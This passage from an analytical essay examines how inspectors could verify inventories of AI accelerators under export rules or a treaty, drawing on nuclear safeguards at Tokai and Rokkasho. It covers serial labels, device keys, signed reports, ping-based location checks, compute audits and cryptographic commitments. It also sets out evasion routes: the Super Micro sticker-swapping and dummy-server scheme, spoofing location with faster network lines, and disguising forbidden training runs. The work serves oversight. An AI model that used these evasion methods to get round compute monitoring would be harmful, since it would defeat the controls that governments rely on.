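Sales records become less reliable with every resale, and Nvidia sells partly through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail, and rate checks of export documents as having low effectiveness because people can forge the documents. Comparing records from different countries can still expose a problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a shipper-receiver difference of $3.2 billion.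 Some of the difference may come from goods only passing through Malaysia, or from customs officers classifying the same shipment differently.

Nvidia's records don't cover chips from makers outside the scheme, such as the accelerators China produces. To count those, a treaty would have to include every party's chip factories, with visits to check their output. Otherwise it would repeat the weakness at Tokai, where plutonium that bypassed the input tank never entered the accounts.

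Undeclared factories would be even harder to detect. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency responded by drawing on a broader range of information about each state. For accelerators, that could include trade data, electricity use and reports from informants.

### What a serial number, a key and a ping each prove

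The Super Micro case also shows how a count can go wrong even when inspectors visit. Prosecutors say the men placed thousands of non-working replica servers in a rented warehouse after the real ones had gone to China. Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there in August 2025. According to the indictment, Sun and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department visit that December, and Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

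A balance based on such a visit would close perfectly. Inspectors need evidence that is harder to transfer than a sticker, and each kind establishes something different:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number on a label | Somebody put this number on this object | Whether the object is genuine or works |
| Device key | A chip with the right secret key is answering now | Where the chip is |
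| Signed report | The chip's identity and the state of its firmware | Where it is, and what it is computing |
| Response time | The chip is within some distance of a known server | Which building it is in |

(The table assumes that nobody has extracted the key or altered the firmware.)

The device key is a secret number embedded in the chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip uses the key to sign it. The random number is different each time, so a recording of an old answer won't work. A signed report works the same way but adds the chip's settings and the version of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, points out that Nvidia's signed reports contain nothing about physical location.

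A location check, or "ping", measures the time between a server's request and the chip's signed answer. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer after a 10-millisecond round trip, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 km. The chip therefore can't be in Guangzhou, in southern China, which is about 2,500 km away. Software can narrow down the position further by combining the chip's answers to several servers.

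A slow answer proves much less, because it could come from a distant chip or a congested network. Making the check more precise also makes it easier to fool. To narrow the location beyond the physical limit, the software has to assume typical internet speeds, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone with faster lines could make a chip appear elsewhere. An attacker who controlled one of the reference servers could falsify the timing directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network-based checks as insufficient on their own. They suit a rule about which country a chip is in much better than a balance that has to show which building the chip is in, and they are weakest near a border.

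Published estimates of how soon this could work differ. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that ping-based tracking would take two to four years and be fairly imprecise. It also judged that the H100's protection against loading older firmware was probably not secure enough, and that new chips might therefore be needed. Avellar and Grunewald, writing more than a year later, estimate that location checks would take about a year and rate their effectiveness as high. The shorter estimate is now more plausible because there is a rudimentary prototype on the H100 and Nvidia is doing its own development work. But a prototype is little evidence of how the method would perform against a state trying to cheat.

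None of these electronic checks works on a server in a box. The dummy servers were in a warehouse, where nobody would have expected them to answer over a network. Inspectors can find dummies by choosing servers at random, switching them on and asking for a signed answer, though this takes effort. If half of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, testing five would have had a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one. If only a tenth had been dummies, inspectors would have needed to test about 29 for a 95 percent chance. The test should use the inspectors' own computer, since a screen supplied by the owner can display anything.

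Inspectors could also have accelerators sent to them instead of visiting the site. Under the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald describe, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular accelerator to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They expect little disruption because data centers already replace failed units. But the American supercomputing center they cite replaced only about 0.45 percent of a fleet of 1,056 accelerators each year. At that rate, the illustrative site would replace 900 units a year instead of the 10,000 assumed earlier, and the 600 checks needed to find 1,000 false entries would increase its yearly replacements by two-thirds.

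The same low rate makes seals more practical. If an inspector checked and sealed a cabinet of 72 accelerators, staff would have to break the seal to replace a failed accelerator only about once every three years, although cables, power supplies and cooling parts also fail. If the seal was intact, inspectors could skip the recount, as they do in Rokkasho's stores. The rate comes from a small fleet with only about five replacements a year, so rates at other sites could differ a good deal.

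### Accelerators that stay in place

Moving plutonium out of a balance area without a record is a violation whatever its intended use, but an accelerator can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack or changing the inventory.

The IAEA also has to consider misuse of a reprocessing plant, for example to process undeclared fuel, and Ehinger and Johnson write that the available measurements could not reliably detect that either. But plutonium produced in secret eventually has to be physically moved, whereas a training run produces a file that can be sent over a network.

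The person using the accelerators may be in another country. Hindustan Times reports that companies have set up data centers in places such as Malaysia that Chinese customers, including Alibaba, can use remotely. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate remote access, although the government could restrict it as a condition of a license, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the government's powers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out remote use because it is generally legal. Even a perfect inventory of the chips in a Malaysian data center would therefore not reveal that a customer in China was using half of them.

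To find out how much each customer uses, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits based on this formula:

**Computing done = peak speed × utilization × active time × number of accelerators**

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a job achieves. Running at 40 percent utilization for 30 days, 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Where the provider can't measure utilization, it would use a standard assumption or an estimate from power consumption. If it assumed 40 percent and the true figure was 50 percent, it would understate the customer's computing by a fifth.

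Computing is thus a bulk quantity, like plutonium in solution, so auditing it involves measurement error that counting accelerators avoided. The illustrative site has 144 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. If its billing and maintenance records accounted for 99 percent of them, the remaining 1.44 million would be enough for two training runs the size of PaLM, based on Shavit's figures for the H100. A bigger site would have more unaccounted-for hours at the same percentage, just as a bigger reprocessing plant has a larger σMUF.

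The strongest reply to the objection is that very large runs are much harder to hide. The hypothetical Chinchilla-1T run would need about 35 million accelerator-hours, a quarter of the site's monthly total. A treaty aimed at the largest models could therefore work with quite poor records. But a customer could divide the work among several providers, so the auditors would need to combine the providers' data. Avellar and Grunewald also caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

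An operator could also describe a forbidden run as permitted work, and the hours would still add up. Workload checks, such as Shavit's stored traces of the model, address this directly. A more ambitious option is the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed secure processor built into the accelerator's package or server to enforce agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because inspectors could rely on the hardware wherever it was. Inspectors would then not need a balance to locate accelerators that had the device, but they would still have to know about those without it.

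### What a live inventory gives away

A company's inventory shows how much computing it has. Weekly changes show when the company is expanding, and a list by hall shows where its most valuable equipment is. A competitor could use these figures to guess when a large training run might begin. A thief or saboteur could use the list to choose a target, and a foreign intelligence service could search it for buildings that serve the military.

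The export-control proposals would collect much of this in one place. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the company would upload its list of serial numbers and a facility layout or rack map before a visit, either to an auditor or to an online platform at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Inspectors would later add photographs marked with the time and location. The same paper describes the bureau as short of money and hampered by outdated technology. Anyone who broke into the platform could obtain the plans of many data centers at once.

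Rokkasho's inspectors handle sensitive drawings the other way round, by leaving them at the plant under two seals. A data center could do the same with its list, and use a cryptographic commitment to prove that nobody has rewritten it:

1. The owner's computer combines each entry with a secret random number and turns the result into a fingerprint, a short code that does not reveal the entry.
2. The owner sends the inspectors all the fingerprints and keeps the list.
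3. The inspectors choose some fingerprints at random.
4. The owner reveals those entries and their random numbers. The inspectors recalculate the fingerprints, then go and look at the accelerators.

This is a mailbox declaration that the inspectors can't read in full. With 600 checks at the illustrative site, they would see 0.3 percent of the list and the total number of entries. Two owners could list the same accelerator and their fingerprints for it would differ, so someone with access to the serial numbers, perhaps the chip maker or a neutral body, would still have to look for duplicates.

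Aggregated figures disclose less, but they are also weaker evidence. At the illustrative site, most of the discrepancies found from serial numbers cancelled out in the total. Monthly totals are therefore suitable for publication but too coarse for verification. National totals may reveal little new, since Epoch AI already uses customs records to estimate each country's share. A state would have more reason to protect the location of particular sites than its total.

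A live connection raises a security question, because a system that can act on the inventory is much more dangerous than one that can only read it, which is all a balance requires. The *5G CATS* design builds enforcement into the hardware, so that it can take action against a chip outside its permitted area. That may suit an exporter, but a government would be reluctant to run its hospitals or armed forces on chips that somebody else could disable. A state outside the United States also might not accept signed reports that only an American company can check. Inspectors could run their own checking service, for the same reason that Ehinger and Johnson came to prefer separate instruments.

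### Starting before the concrete sets

The IAEA began work on Rokkasho in 1987, or in 1988 according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a paper from the plant's operator and the American branch of the French nuclear company Orano. Construction started in 1993 and tests with spent fuel in March 2006, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Despite this early start, the inspectors could not say at first what they needed, and the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult. By the final stage, the IAEA's project team had about 35 members. Adding authentication features late made the equipment significantly more expensive. For J-MOX next door, the IAEA launched its project in 2005, five years before construction began, according to Chew and colleagues.

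The electronic part of an accelerator scheme looks cheap beside Rokkasho's measuring systems, though the comparison can't be exact without a total cost for the plant's safeguards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware for location checks, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the reference servers. The upper figure is half a percent of what the company in the Super Micro case spent on servers.

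Staff would cost more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) reports that the bureau's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms while its duties have grown. The government has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want accredited private auditors to share the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Accelerators have one advantage over tanks: owners replace them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and every chip stayed in use, today's stock would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two. An inspectorate could put up with poor identity checks on older chips for a while, as long as the new ones had secure keys and firmware. A large building stays in use much longer, so the features that belong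 to the building are more urgent:

| Feature to design in | What it would help to catch |
|---|---|
| A few guarded gates with a scanner at each | Units that arrive or leave without a record |
| A separate store for spares and repairs, with a bench for switching units on | Dummies and false repairs |
| Cabinets that inspectors can seal | Swaps between counts |
| A locked room and protected cable routes for the inspectors' computer | Altered reports |
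| Independent power meters in each hall | Undeclared computing |
| An on-site room where inspectors can read the full list | Falsified lists, without the list leaving the site |

(An interpretation, based on the methods above and the experience at Rokkasho.)

Most of these would probably add little to the cost of a building that is still being designed. Installing them later should be easier than at Rokkasho, because there are no radioactive cells to work around, but the accelerators would be idle during the work. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per accelerator, shutting down a hall of 20,000 for a week to fit power meters would cost about $6.7 million in lost income.
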